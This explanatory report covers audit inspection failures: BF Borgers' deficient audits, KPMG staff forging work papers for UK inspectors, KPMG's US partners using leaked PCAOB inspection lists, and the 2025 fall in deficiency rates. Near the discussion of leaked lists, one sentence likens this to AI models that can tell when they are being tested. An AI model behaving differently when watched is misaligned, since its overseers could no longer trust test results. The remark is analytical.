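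In 2019, when BF Borgers had 80 issuer clients, PCAOB inspectors reviewed nine of its audits and found eight deficient. The PCAOB's report on the firm dated 16 August 2021 must cover that inspection, because the board did not inspect the firm in 2020. By the start of the 2021 inspection, the firm had 168 clients.

Inspectors reviewed ten BF Borgers audits and found all ten deficient, according to the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022). For one technology company, the firm checked revenue by comparing it with the previous year's figure and comparing some of it with the company's own information system. For an industrial company, it did a significant share of the audit work after issuing its opinion. These deficiencies look much more serious than those at EY. BF Borgers sent no written response to the draft report, and the final report is dated 22 December 2022.

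The most serious findings about BF Borgers were in Part II of its inspection report. One partner had been responsible for 147 issuer audits in a year. Even working 2,000 hours on nothing else, that partner would have had less than 14 hours for each. Before a firm signs an opinion, a second qualified person has to review the team's main judgements. At BF Borgers, two people did this for about 96 percent of the audits, and the inspectors thought that neither appeared to have the necessary knowledge. Both signed off through a shared login with the initials "DA". Audit partners could also use it, so a partner could have approved his own audit without leaving any sign of it. The inspectors had raised many of the same problems in 2019. They wrote that the firm's leaders did not appear to be balancing growth with quality.

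Under the 12-month rule, the PCAOB could not publish any of this before late December 2023, and the firm continued to operate in the meantime. In the 2022 inspection, all 11 of the audits reviewed were deficient, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers*. CPAB, Canada's audit regulator, inspected two of the firm's files in 2023 and made 19 significant findings (*Enforcement Report*, 2024). It imposed measures on the firm that November and later ended its right to audit Canadian issuers, which it announced in April 2024. The SEC's order followed on 3 May.

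BF Borgers went on auditing for more than four years after inspectors first found nearly all of its sampled work deficient, and for more than two and a half years after the date of the first report. The secrecy of Part II only partly explains this. Part I was public, so an audit committee could have read that eight out of nine audits had failed. Companies hired the firm anyway, and some may have wanted a signed opinion at a low price more than a thorough audit. Even a very bad inspection report doesn't suspend a firm. To revoke a registration, the PCAOB has to bring a confidential disciplinary case, and outsiders don't know whether it had started one against BF Borgers.

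The SEC found that work papers falsely recorded reviews by Benjamin Borgers and by the quality reviewer. The PCAOB's published inspection report criticised missing tests, late work and the shared login, but did not accuse the firm of fabricating anything. The inspectors may have missed the false records, because a missing test is much easier to spot in the auditor's file than a recorded meeting that never took place. They may also have had suspicions and passed them to the SEC, but the public would not know because such referrals are confidential too.

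The SEC's ban took effect the day it was announced. The SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024), issued that day, explained that the firm's clients needed a new auditor before they could file audited accounts again.

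## Audit work papers and the false Carillion documents

Inspectors judge an audit mainly by reading its file, so the rules on what auditors must write down, and when, limit what an inspection can find. For audits of issuers, those rules are in the PCAOB's audit documentation standard, *AS 1215*. It covers memos, spreadsheets, letters from customers confirming what they owe, and anything else that supports the auditor's conclusions.

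### The experienced-auditor test

The audit file must contain enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand what work the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. It must also show who did and who reviewed each piece of work, and when. The PCAOB assumes that this reader understands auditing and has studied the company's industry. The team does not need to explain what a sales journal is, but it cannot rely on anything that only its own members know. The PCAOB based this requirement on the documentation rules for government audits, written by what is now the Government Accountability Office.

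Auditors have to write more about items that are riskier or require more judgement. An estimate of future losses on a building contract needs a much fuller explanation than a bank balance.

The team must also keep any evidence that was inconsistent with its final conclusion on a significant matter, and record how it responded. It must record disagreements about important accounting questions too, including those with colleagues it consulted. Carl Bass's objections to Enron's accounting are the sort of disagreement that belongs in the file.

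### An entry that fails and an entry that passes

Take the company from the first section, with 1,000 invoices and $1 million of revenue. The auditor tests every twentieth invoice and then writes this:

> Tested a sample of 2025 sales invoices. No significant exceptions. Revenue is fairly stated.

This fails. An outsider can't tell how many invoices the auditor tested or which ones, what the auditor compared them with, or how large an error would have counted as significant. There is no name or date on it either. The following entry describes the same test and passes:

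> This test checks that recorded sales took place and that the amounts are right. From the sales journal for 1 January to 31 December 2025, which lists invoices 1 to 1,000, I selected 50 by taking every 20th invoice starting with number 7. I compared each with the signed delivery note and the customer's payment on the bank statement. I found one exception, invoice 247, which is for $1,500 although the delivery note and payment support $1,000. The projected overstatement is $500 ÷ (50 / 1,000) = $10,000, which is below the tolerable misstatement of $50,000. I conclude that the test supports recorded revenue. Done by R.L., 9 February 2026. Reviewed by T.M., 12 February 2026.

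Another auditor could use this entry to work out all 50 invoice numbers, check the arithmetic and, with access to the company's records, repeat the whole test. AS 1215 doesn't require copies of the 50 invoices. For a sample taken at regular intervals, it is enough to record the source, the starting point and the interval. Auditors must, however, keep copies or extracts of significant contracts they inspect. The PCAOB also expects proper documentation behind each completed step, not just initials on a checklist.

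The auditor who wrote the short entry may have done the same work. If the gap is discovered after the file has closed, the auditor must show, with persuasive evidence from elsewhere, that the team did enough. A spoken explanation can clarify written evidence but does not count on its own. This rule is hard on an honest auditor with poor notes, but it is hard to see how an inspector could apply a softer one, since an auditor who had skipped the test would give the same spoken explanation.

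The long entry has a weakness too. Somebody who never opened a delivery note could type it in ten minutes.

### Closing the file

The team must finish its work, and the partner must finish reviewing it, before the firm releases its opinion. The PCAOB has cut the time the firm then has to assemble the final file from 45 days to 14 (Federal Register, 2024). For firms with more than 100 issuer clients in 2024, the new limit applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. For everyone else it starts a year later, so many small firms will first have to meet it in early 2027, for their audits of 2026. The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents the audit profession, supported the change as long as firms had time to prepare.

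After the deadline, nobody may delete anything from the file. Auditors may add to it, but each addition must carry the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for adding it. A firm can put a forgotten document in the file months later without breaking the rules if it does so openly.

The firm must keep the file for seven years from the day it lets the company use its opinion. Under Section 802 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, anyone who destroys or falsifies records to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, and an auditor who knowingly and wilfully breaks the rules on keeping work papers faces up to 10.

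### What KPMG's staff gave the inspectors

Audits of purely British companies fall under a similar standard instead of AS 1215, and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK audit regulator, also relies on the audit file when it inspects them. The FRC inspected KPMG's 2014 audit of Regenersis, an outsourcing company, in 2015 and KPMG's 2016 audit of the construction company Carillion in 2017, according to Osborne Clarke's *FRC obtains significant sanctions against audit team members* (2022). Carillion collapsed in January 2018.

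In both inspections, KPMG staff altered documents or wrote new ones and gave them to the inspectors as papers from the original audit. According to *The FRC Disciplinary Tribunal's Decision in KPMG* (Highley, Bubb Humfryes and Grantham, 2023), their cover story was that the team had accidentally left the papers out of the file.

The false Regenersis paper concerned goodwill, the amount a company pays for another business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. An independent disciplinary tribunal found that Alistair Wright, a senior manager, and Adam Bennett, a manager, had a role in creating it. The paper described audit work that nobody had done, and the two men misled the inspectors about when it was written. The findings are in the FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022).

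For Carillion, staff invented minutes of "clearance" meetings, the year-end discussions between KPMG's main audit team and the overseas auditors who had examined parts of the group. Wright told Pratik Paw, a 25-year-old assistant manager who had volunteered to help with the inspection, to copy minutes into an old document. Paw had not yet qualified as an accountant. He said he had followed the instruction "without thought", but the tribunal held that the instruction would have made anyone suspicious, because its only conceivable purpose was to pass the minutes off as notes from the time (City A.M.'s *Junior KPMG auditor 'should have questioned' manager's instructions, tribunal says*).

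Another senior manager, Richard Kitchen, made a spreadsheet that purported to record how the team had chosen which construction contracts to test, but some of the work in it had never taken place. The FCA's *Carillion plc (in liquidation)* (2026), a notice from the UK's financial conduct regulator, describes internal reports from the construction business in August and October 2016 that showed about £172 million in forecasts that the business's managers thought Carillion was unlikely to recover. An audit team that tested the wrong contracts could easily have missed the problem.

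### The 2022 tribunal

The hearing began in January 2022 and lasted five weeks. Peter Meehan, the partner in charge of the Carillion audit, denied any part in the forgery and said junior colleagues had done it without his knowledge, according to City A.M.'s *Ex-KPMG partner blames junior colleagues for fabricated documents*. The tribunal found him dishonest over the minutes but not over the contract spreadsheet, although it held that he had acted without integrity.

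Stuart Smith, the director who led the Regenersis audit, settled shortly before the hearing and admitted recklessly misleading the inspectors. The case against him was about what he had told them of Meehan's role in that audit, according to *The Executive Counsel to the FRC v KPMG*, a summary by the prosecuting lawyers' chambers, QEB Hollis Whiteman. The table gives the result for each person, where "exclusion" means exclusion from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, a professional body.

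| Person | Role | Finding | Fine | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Meehan | Carillion audit partner | Dishonest over the minutes | £250,000 | 10 years |
| Stuart Smith | Regenersis audit director | Reckless (settled) | £150,000 | 3 years |
| Alistair Wright | Senior manager | Dishonest in both inspections | £45,000 | 8 years |
| Adam Bennett | Manager, later senior manager | Dishonest in both inspections | £40,000 | 8 years |
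| Richard Kitchen | Senior manager | Dishonest over the minutes and the spreadsheet | £30,000 | 7 years |
| Pratik Paw | Assistant manager | Lacked integrity, not dishonest | None | None (severe reprimand) |

The FRC's lawyers had asked for much heavier penalties. They wanted fines of £100,000 to £400,000 and exclusions of 12 to 15 years for the partner and senior managers, and a £50,000 fine and four years' exclusion for Paw. Osborne Clarke, which acted for one of the accused, says the tribunal accepted that none of them stood to gain financially.

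KPMG admitted liability for what its people had done. The tribunal set a fine of £20 million and reduced it to £14.4 million because KPMG had reported itself, co-operated and made admissions. KPMG also agreed to pay £3.95 million in costs and had to appoint an independent reviewer to examine how it deals with inspections.

The case was about deceiving inspectors. In it, the FRC did not allege that either audit was bad or that either company's accounts were wrong. The tribunal rejected one further allegation about the content of the minutes. The FRC investigated the Carillion audits separately and fined KPMG £21 million over them in October 2023.

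### How the forgery came out

The inspectors did not discover the forgery, and the tribunal said the misconduct came to light only because KPMG reported it. The FRC opened its investigation in November 2018, after KPMG had reported problems with the Carillion inspection, and widened it in July 2019 after a further report from KPMG about Regenersis (FRC (2021)). By then the false goodwill paper had gone undetected for about four years. Highley and colleagues quote the tribunal as calling the emails and other records that KPMG handed over "fundamental" to its decisions.

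The FRC's *Disciplinary Tribunal Report following sanctions against KPMG LLP and others* (2022) says the tribunal found KPMG's conduct impressive after the firm discovered the problem. But the FRC had already announced an investigation of the Carillion audit in January 2018, so KPMG may have come forward partly because it expected the emails to come out anyway. A firm whose client had not collapsed would have felt less pressure to report. Nobody can use self-reported cases to estimate how common such forgeries are, but this one shows that a forged paper can go undetected in an inspection.

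### What inspectors can check beyond the file

An inspection team spends about a week on each engagement on average, according to Aobdia, who studies PCAOB inspections. Interviews are good at exposing auditors who did not understand what they signed, because a manager who accepted a client's estimate without thinking will struggle to explain why it was reasonable. Interviews work less well when several members of the audit team have agreed on a lie. The KPMG staff made false statements to the inspectors about when and how they had created the papers.

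Inspectors can repeat some of an auditor's work from the file alone. For the passing entry above, they could recalculate the $10,000 and check that the selection rule produces invoice number 247. They could not compare invoice 247 with its delivery note unless the auditor had kept a copy. The PCAOB's published inspection procedures for 2026 do not mention repeating an auditor's tests.

Some audit tests cannot be repeated. Nobody can recount last December's inventory in August, but an inspector can rerun a test of an AI model if someone has kept the model and the test inputs.

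Dated electronic records would protect inspectors against forgery better than more interviews would. Under AS 1215's closing rule, a document that first appears during an inspection, months after the audit, should carry a recent date and an explanation. An inspector can see what has changed by comparing the file at the deadline with the file on the day of the inspection. This comparison would not catch false entries made before the deadline, such as BF Borgers's records of planning meetings that never took place.

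### Does inspection reward paperwork?

Many auditors complain that inspection has made them better at documentation than at auditing. Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter (2019), in *PCAOB Inspections*, collected 55 surveys and 20 interviews from auditors of various ranks and firms between 2012 and 2017. The auditors described excessive documentation and a "box ticking" approach that left less room for critical thinking. Some thought that being a good auditor now came at the expense of being a good accountant, because process took attention away from difficult accounting questions. If they are right, inspection could make audits worse without inspectors noticing, because the files would look excellent.

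Johnson, Keune and Winchel (2018), in *U.S. Auditors' Perceptions of the PCAOB Inspection Process*, interviewed 20 experienced auditors and found that they complied because they feared enforcement, not because they shared the PCAOB's view of a good audit. An auditor in that position has a strong reason to document whatever an inspector might ask for, useful or not. Calabria, a PCAOB board member, expressed a similar concern in 2026, saying that each "layer of documentation" uses up money, time and professional attention, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspection program*. He was speaking about the board's new quality control rules, but the point applies to audit files as well.

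The profession also points out that inspection findings seldom lead to corrected accounts. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* says that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 resulted in a restatement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most accounts are roughly right anyway, so few restatements would follow even if every finding reflected skipped work. The 312 also include audits in which inspectors found nothing wrong.

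However, the auditors whom Westermann and colleagues studied also believed that inspection had improved audit quality. This deserves some weight, because people who resent a process have little reason to praise it. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries, and 78 percent thought that auditors frequently or very frequently changed their general audit procedures because of inspections. These inspectors were judging their own influence, though, and a changed procedure is not necessarily better.

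The PCAOB's reports also separate some paperwork faults from failures to get enough evidence. EY's missing work papers appear in Part I.B, while the finding on Issuer C's foreign profits appears in Part I.A. More careful notes of what Issuer C's managers said would not have fixed that audit.

Inspectors still have to decide from the record whether the auditor did the work, so some Part I.A findings may concern good work that the auditor documented badly. The two sides disagree mainly about how often this happens. The way firms fix the findings would give a good indication, because a firm that did the work can often produce an old email or a dated spreadsheet to prove it, while a firm that skipped the work has to go back to the client and do it. The PCAOB does not publish how many findings are resolved each way.

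## KPMG's use of leaked PCAOB inspection lists

Senior partners at KPMG's American firm obtained confidential PCAOB lists of the audit files to be inspected each year from 2015 to 2017. In 2016 they had colleagues review some of the listed files again before the inspectors saw them. The American firm is a separate partnership from KPMG's British firm, whose staff forged documents during an inspection in the Carillion case.

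In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found 23 of 50 KPMG audits deficient, or 46 percent, up from 34 percent a year earlier, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order whose facts KPMG admitted. The rate rose to 54 percent in 2014, according to *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO. That December the PCAOB's board rebuked KPMG's leaders, and one partner later described the meeting in court as "sort of a punch in the gut".

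Six people were at the centre of what followed.

| Person | Position | Part in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| David Middendorf | Head of KPMG's national office, which was responsible for audit quality | Approved the use of the lists |
| Thomas Whittle | KPMG partner in charge of inspections, under Middendorf | Asked Sweet for the 2015 list |
| David Britt | KPMG banking partner | Gave audit teams a cover story |
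| Brian Sweet | PCAOB inspector of KPMG, then a KPMG partner from May 2015 | Brought the 2015 list and led re-reviews in 2016 |
| Cynthia Holder | PCAOB inspections leader, then a KPMG executive director from August 2015 | Passed Wada's lists to Sweet |
| Jeffrey Wada | PCAOB inspections leader until February 2017 | Leaked the 2016 and 2017 lists |

### Hiring an inspector

KPMG paid Sweet $525,000, more than double what he had earned at the PCAOB. Before leaving the board, he copied confidential files to a hard drive, including the list of KPMG audits it planned to inspect in 2015, the areas inspectors would concentrate on, and the criteria for choosing audits.

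On Sweet's first day, Middendorf and other partners asked him over lunch about the inspection plans. Sweet testified that Middendorf told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Middendorf testified that he had wanted Sweet to share only what he was allowed to. Within days Whittle had the full list and forwarded it to Middendorf with the note "We will not be broadcasting this."

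KPMG had already locked the work papers for all but two of the audits on that list, and the SEC found no sign that anyone changed papers because of it. But Sweet told some partners why the inspectors had picked their audits, so that the partners could prepare for the first meeting. By his account, Middendorf and Whittle also told him to share what he knew with a consultant whom KPMG had hired to predict the 2016 selections. He also sent the board's confidential criticisms of another firm's audit of a Spanish bank to a KPMG partner who was pitching for a different Spanish bank's business.

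Holder started sending Sweet confidential documents while she was still at the PCAOB. While inspecting a KPMG audit, she also asked him whether to write up a possible problem. Sweet testified that he advised against it and that she agreed. KPMG hired her that summer.

### The 2016 re-reviews

In March 2016 the PCAOB passed Wada over for a promotion. On 28 March he phoned Holder and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients, nearly all of them banks or other financial companies, whose audits the board planned to inspect. Holder told Sweet, and Sweet told the others.

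KPMG had signed its opinions on all 13 audits, but the 45 days that auditors then had to assemble the final file had not run out. Until they did, the firm could revise the papers without recording its changes as dated additions, which the rules require after the deadline.

The partners concentrated on seven banks from the list. All seven were already in an internal programme that checked how 35 KPMG audit teams had tested the allowance for loan losses, a bank's estimate of how much of its lending it will not get back. KPMG had often failed inspections on this estimate. To make the interest in the seven look routine, Britt emailed the partners on all 35 audits and claimed that the firm needed more information to finish the programme. Whittle told the group to keep the real reason within a "circle of trust". Over the next few weeks Sweet, Holder and others read the audit papers and proposed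 changes, and the audit teams decided which to accept.

Sweet testified that in one case the re-review found faults so serious that KPMG changed the conclusion of the audit. This probably benefited the company's investors. KPMG also alerted the PCAOB to the problem, which discouraged the inspectors from looking at that audit.

KPMG's 2016 inspection results were much better. Inspectors made no comments on the general part of the allowance, which covers loans as a group. They marked two of the bank audits that Sweet had reviewed as "positive quality events", meaning the board wanted to learn what had made them so good. In a presentation for the PCAOB, KPMG credited its own quality controls. Whittle worried that without another list the deficiencies would return and be hard to explain.

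After the scheme came out, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks to replace the compromised inspections and found six of the ten audits deficient on the allowance. The comparison is inexact because these were different banks, the six findings may have involved individual loans as well as the general allowance, and inspectors who had just learned of the scheme may have looked harder. But the gap is large, and the same firm audited both groups in the same year.

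### The partner who reported it

By January 2017 Wada was hoping for a job at KPMG. He gave Holder a preliminary list of that year's inspections and emailed her his CV, offering to name KPMG partners he had inspected in Tokyo. In February he texted her that he had the "grocery list" and then read her 47 stock ticker symbols, which she took to be the final inspection list.

This list was more valuable than the earlier ones because the audits were still under way. KPMG could do extra work before signing, and it had already assigned more people to two audits on the January list. Sweet asked what to do with the new names. Middendorf replied that the information was "too good not to use".

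Sweet then warned a partner that her audit was on the list. She suspected how he knew and told her supervisor, and the matter reached the firm's lawyers, according to the Justice Department's *Former KPMG Executive And Former PCAOB Employee Convicted Of Wire Fraud*. Sweet testified that he burned some of the evidence in his backyard barbecue. As in the British case, the regulator learned of the deception from the firm, when KPMG reported it to the PCAOB. If Sweet had been more careful about whom he told, the inspectors might have kept believing that KPMG's audits were improving.

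### Why a leaked list ruins the measurement

Inspectors cannot read every audit file, so they read some and treat them as evidence of how the firm works. That is reasonable only if the firm did the chosen audits the same way as the rest. Suppose a firm has 1,500 audits, of which 600 (40 percent) are deficient, and the PCAOB picks 50. The PCAOB usually picks by risk, but if these 50 were typical, 20 of them would be deficient.

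1. If the firm does not know the selection, a thorough inspection finds 20 deficient audits out of 50, and the reported rate is 40 percent.
2. If the firm has the list, it sends good people to re-read the 50 files. They find and repair 15 of the 20 bad ones and miss five.
3. The inspectors then find five deficient audits out of 50, and the reported rate is 10 percent.
4. Nobody has touched the other 1,450 audits, of which 580 are deficient. Across the whole firm, 585 of 1,500 are still deficient, or 39 percent.

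The reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of bad files that the firm failed to repair:

40% × (1 − 15/20) = 10%

The firm has cut its published deficiency rate by three-quarters, to 10 percent, by repairing one audit in a hundred. The inspectors cannot tell this from their results, because a firm whose overall deficiency rate really had fallen to 10 percent would produce the same results. Inspecting 100 audits would not help if the longer list leaked too.

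A partial list distorts the reported rate less. Wada read out 13 names in 2016. If the firm learns only that many of the 50, about five of the bad files will be among them, and repairing four lowers the reported rate from 40 to 32 percent.

False results can also mislead later inspections. According to the PCAOB's *2022 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2024), inspectors focus particularly on areas with recurring deficiencies, so a firm that hides its weakness in auditing loan losses may face less scrutiny there the next year. AI models that can tell when someone is testing them pose the same difficulty.

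### The settlement and the exam cheating

In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million. It admitted the facts, whereas firms usually settle without admitting or denying anything.

The penalty also covered cheating on internal exams. KPMG's auditors had to pass a test after each online training course, and people at every level, including partners in charge of audits, sent one another the answers. Until late 2015, some also lowered the pass mark by changing a number in the test's web link. Some auditors passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right, and 28 people changed the mark at least four times. Some of the exams were part of training that the SEC had ordered in 2017 after KPMG failed to audit an oil and gas company properly. Nobody had reported the answer-sharing to the firm's ethics hotline before KPMG began to investigate.

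KPMG had to hire an independent consultant to check its ethics controls, and its auditors had to take at least 12 hours of ethics training a year. California's accountancy board later fined the firm $1.3 million, according to Compliance Week's *All KPMG cheating scandal articles*.

### The convictions and the appeal

Prosecutors announced charges against all six in January 2018, when an SEC enforcement chief called the scheme "literally stealing the exam" (Accounting Today's *US audit overseer PCAOB under scrutiny as 6 charged in KPMG leak*). Sweet, Whittle, Britt and Holder pleaded guilty. Middendorf and Wada went to trial, and in March 2019 a jury convicted them of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both stayed free on bail while they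 appealed. Holder received eight months, according to the Justice Department's *Former PCAOB Inspections Leader And KPMG Executive Director Sentenced*. Whittle received no prison time.

The appeal depended on whether an inspection list is property, because the federal wire fraud law covers schemes to take money or property. The trial judge had considered the lists property because the PCAOB had spent time and resources making them. In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of officials who had closed traffic lanes to a bridge to punish a mayor. The Court held that the officials had abused their power to regulate traffic but had not set out to take property. In December 2022, the federal appeals court in New York applied the same reasoning to leaked plans from the agency that runs Medicare.

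Prosecutors gave up the KPMG case the following July, conceding in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement* that they had not proved the lists were property, because the information had value only for regulating. The court sent the case back in December 2023 so that they could drop the charges, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. The four guilty pleas were also thrown out. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that the judge vacated Holder's conviction for conspiring to defraud the SEC, even though it did not depend on whether the lists were property.

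KPMG's admissions still stand, but no criminal conviction in the case does. The SEC's settlement rested on a PCAOB rule about integrity rather than the wire fraud law. Anyone who leaks a future list has less reason to fear prison, so the main deterrents are losing a job and a career. The SEC has barred Whittle and Britt indefinitely from practising before it.

### What the PCAOB changed

The PCAOB tightened its safeguards on confidential information as soon as it learned of the leak in 2017, according to its chairman's *Statement on DOJ Charges and SEC Enforcement Actions*, which gave no details. *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak* (Haggerty, 2018) reported that the board also barred senior staff for a year from seeking jobs at the firms they inspect. The existing ethics code had restricted former staff's dealings with the board but had not stopped Sweet from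 joining the firm he inspected. By January 2018 a new chairman was reviewing the ban.

By then the SEC had replaced the whole board for the first time. It later commissioned a governance review from Kalorama Legal Services, a law firm led by former SEC chairman Harvey Pitt. The firm's *Report on the Corporate Governance of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2021) found that the PCAOB recorded who opened documents in its libraries, but nobody monitored the records in real time. No system stopped staff from emailing those documents to outsiders, and no express policy forbade them from forwarding confidential information to their personal accounts. Inspection plans may have been better protected than other documents, but these gaps were still surprising almost four years after the leak became public, especially since Holder had sent Sweet a confidential document from her personal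 email.

PCAOB inspectors now choose some audits at random and some audit areas unpredictably, which makes it harder for a consultant to guess what they will read, but a stolen list can include those choices too.

Shorter deadlines for closing files help more. KPMG now locks its electronic papers within two business days of issuing a report, while the PCAOB's new limit is 14 days. Either limit would probably have forced the 2016 team to leave dated changes that an inspector could see. Neither would have helped in 2017, when the list arrived before the audits were finished. The PCAOB could address this by waiting until files are locked to choose which audits to inspect, but inspections would then start later.

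### Inspectors who join the firms

Many people besides Sweet and Holder moved between the PCAOB and the Big Four. POGO searched LinkedIn in November 2019 and found more than 340 PCAOB employees who had worked for a Big Four firm, over 40 percent of the staff. More than 160 people had gone from the PCAOB to the Big Four. Among current employees who had moved directly in either direction, half did so within two months. These counts exclude anyone without a public profile.

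Inspectors have to understand auditing, and most people learn it at the large firms. But an inspector may go easy on a future employer. Sweet testified that one PCAOB employee sent him a CV and then was lenient with KPMG on an inspection.

Hendricks, Landsman and Pena-Romera (2022), in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*, found that large firms hired more former PCAOB employees after inspectors had reported more deficiencies. The study covered 2,361 inspections and 104 former inspection staff who had taken senior jobs at the 11 largest firms, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires by improving audit quality*. Firms that hired more of these staff later had fewer deficiencies, though not in the year the hires arrived.

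Whittle told Sweet that he was most valuable on his first day, because what he knew would go out of date. If firms hired mainly for such confidential information, their results should improve at once. The delayed improvement suggests that the new hires were teaching colleagues to do better audits, though they may also have been teaching them what inspectors look for. A firm that hires after an unusually bad year would probably improve somewhat anyway.

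KPMG told POGO that it no longer recruits directly from its regulators or directly hires anyone who worked on KPMG matters as a regulator. People still move from audit firms to the regulator, and a retired Big Four partner became the PCAOB's chair in 2026. The board's 2026 budget cut the chair's salary by 52 percent and the other members' by 42 percent, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’*, and reduced the pay of the highest-paid senior staff by an unspecified amount. Sweet more than doubled his pay by moving from the PCAOB to KPMG, and the cuts will make such a move more tempting for senior staff.

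## The 2025 fall in audit deficiency rates and the 2026 redesign of inspections

In its 2025 inspections, the PCAOB found 8 percent of the Big Four audits it reviewed deficient, down from 20 percent in 2024. By the time the PCAOB published the results in August 2026, its budget had shrunk, the SEC had replaced most of its board, and its new chairman wanted inspectors to focus more on firms' quality control systems. Observers disagree about whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient.

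### Six years of deficiency rates

| Inspection year | Big Four | All inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 38% |
| 2025 | 8% | 23% |

The figures up to 2023 come from Ho (2025), *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. The later figures come from an October 2026 PCAOB staff report, as described by Jha (2026) in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The PCAOB's earlier *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gave an all-firm deficiency rate of 39 percent for 2024.

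Inspectors mostly read audits of the previous year's accounts, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025). The 2020 inspections therefore largely covered work done before the pandemic, while the next two rounds covered audits by teams who were often working from home. That may explain part of the rise in the deficiency rate to 26 percent. PCAOB staff suggested that the rate fell in 2024 because firms had insisted on more face-to-face work, trained people better, spent more on quality and improved supervision, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Spotlight on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

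*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the results for the six largest American firms, all members of global networks. The table shows how many of the inspected audits were deficient.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
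| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |

PCAOB staff reviewed parts of 780 audits by 143 firms in 2025. The six firms in the table had 39 deficient audits out of 312, which implies that about 30 percent of the other firms' inspected audits were deficient. Jha reports that the deficiency rate at American firms outside the networks fell from 52 to 18 percent for those with more than 100 issuer clients, and from 53 to 32 percent for smaller ones. The PCAOB inspects a different set of small firms each year, so the change of firms may explain some of the fall in that group. The rate fell from 76 to 58 percent at foreign firms outside the networks and rose from 24 to 26 percent at foreign members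 of the networks.

### What three deficient audits in 64 can show

Suppose that 13 percent of the audits the PCAOB might have picked at EY, using the same method, were deficient. The chance that a sample of 64 would contain three or fewer deficient audits is the sum of the chances of none, one, two and three:

0.0001 + 0.0013 + 0.0061 + 0.0187 = 0.026

By the usual statistical convention, EY's result is compatible with any underlying deficiency rate from about 1 to about 13 percent. If 13 percent of its audits were deficient, the chance of finding three or fewer deficient audits would be about one in 38. If 1 percent were deficient, the chance of finding three or more would be about the same.

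The 2025 ranking of the Big Four is very weak evidence of which firms audit better. KPMG had eight deficient audits and EY had three, but two equally good firms would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in five.

The range of 1 to 13 percent also doesn't apply to EY's other audits, because the PCAOB picks mostly by risk. A shift toward picking ordinary audits, which could lower a firm's rate, doesn't fit EY's figures. About three-quarters of the EY audits inspected in 2023, 2024 and 2025 were picked by risk, and the deficient share of those fell from about 40 percent to about 6 percent. The PCAOB might still have changed its idea of which audits are risky.

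Luck is a poor explanation for EY's fall from 18 deficient audits to three. Over the two years, EY had 21 deficient audits out of 128. If its work had been equally good in both years, the probability that three or fewer of the 21 would fall in 2025 is about 1 in 3,600. EY stands out partly because its fall was unusually large, and at least one of six firms is more likely to have a lucky year than any particular firm is. Multiplying the probability by six to allow for this still gives only about 1 in 600.

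The Big Four's combined fall, from 50 deficient audits in 255 to 20 in 256, is far too large to be chance. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a sceptical post on Columbia Law School's blog, puts the odds of a chance fall at 1 in 14,000 for the Big Four and 1 in 6,000 for EY. The EY figure is somewhat too extreme, but the post is right that something changed. For KPMG alone, whose count fell from 13 to eight, luck is a reasonable explanation, since chance would produce a fall at least that large about one time in six.

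### Better audits, softer inspections or fewer trivial findings

Leaving aside findings that are simply mistaken, the published rate is the product of three things:

published rate = share of inspected audits with a serious gap × share of those gaps that inspectors find × share of the findings that survive into the final report

The published deficiency rate falls when audits improve, but it also falls when inspections are less strict or when the PCAOB removes findings from draft reports. Readers see only the published rate, so they can't tell from it which of these caused a fall.

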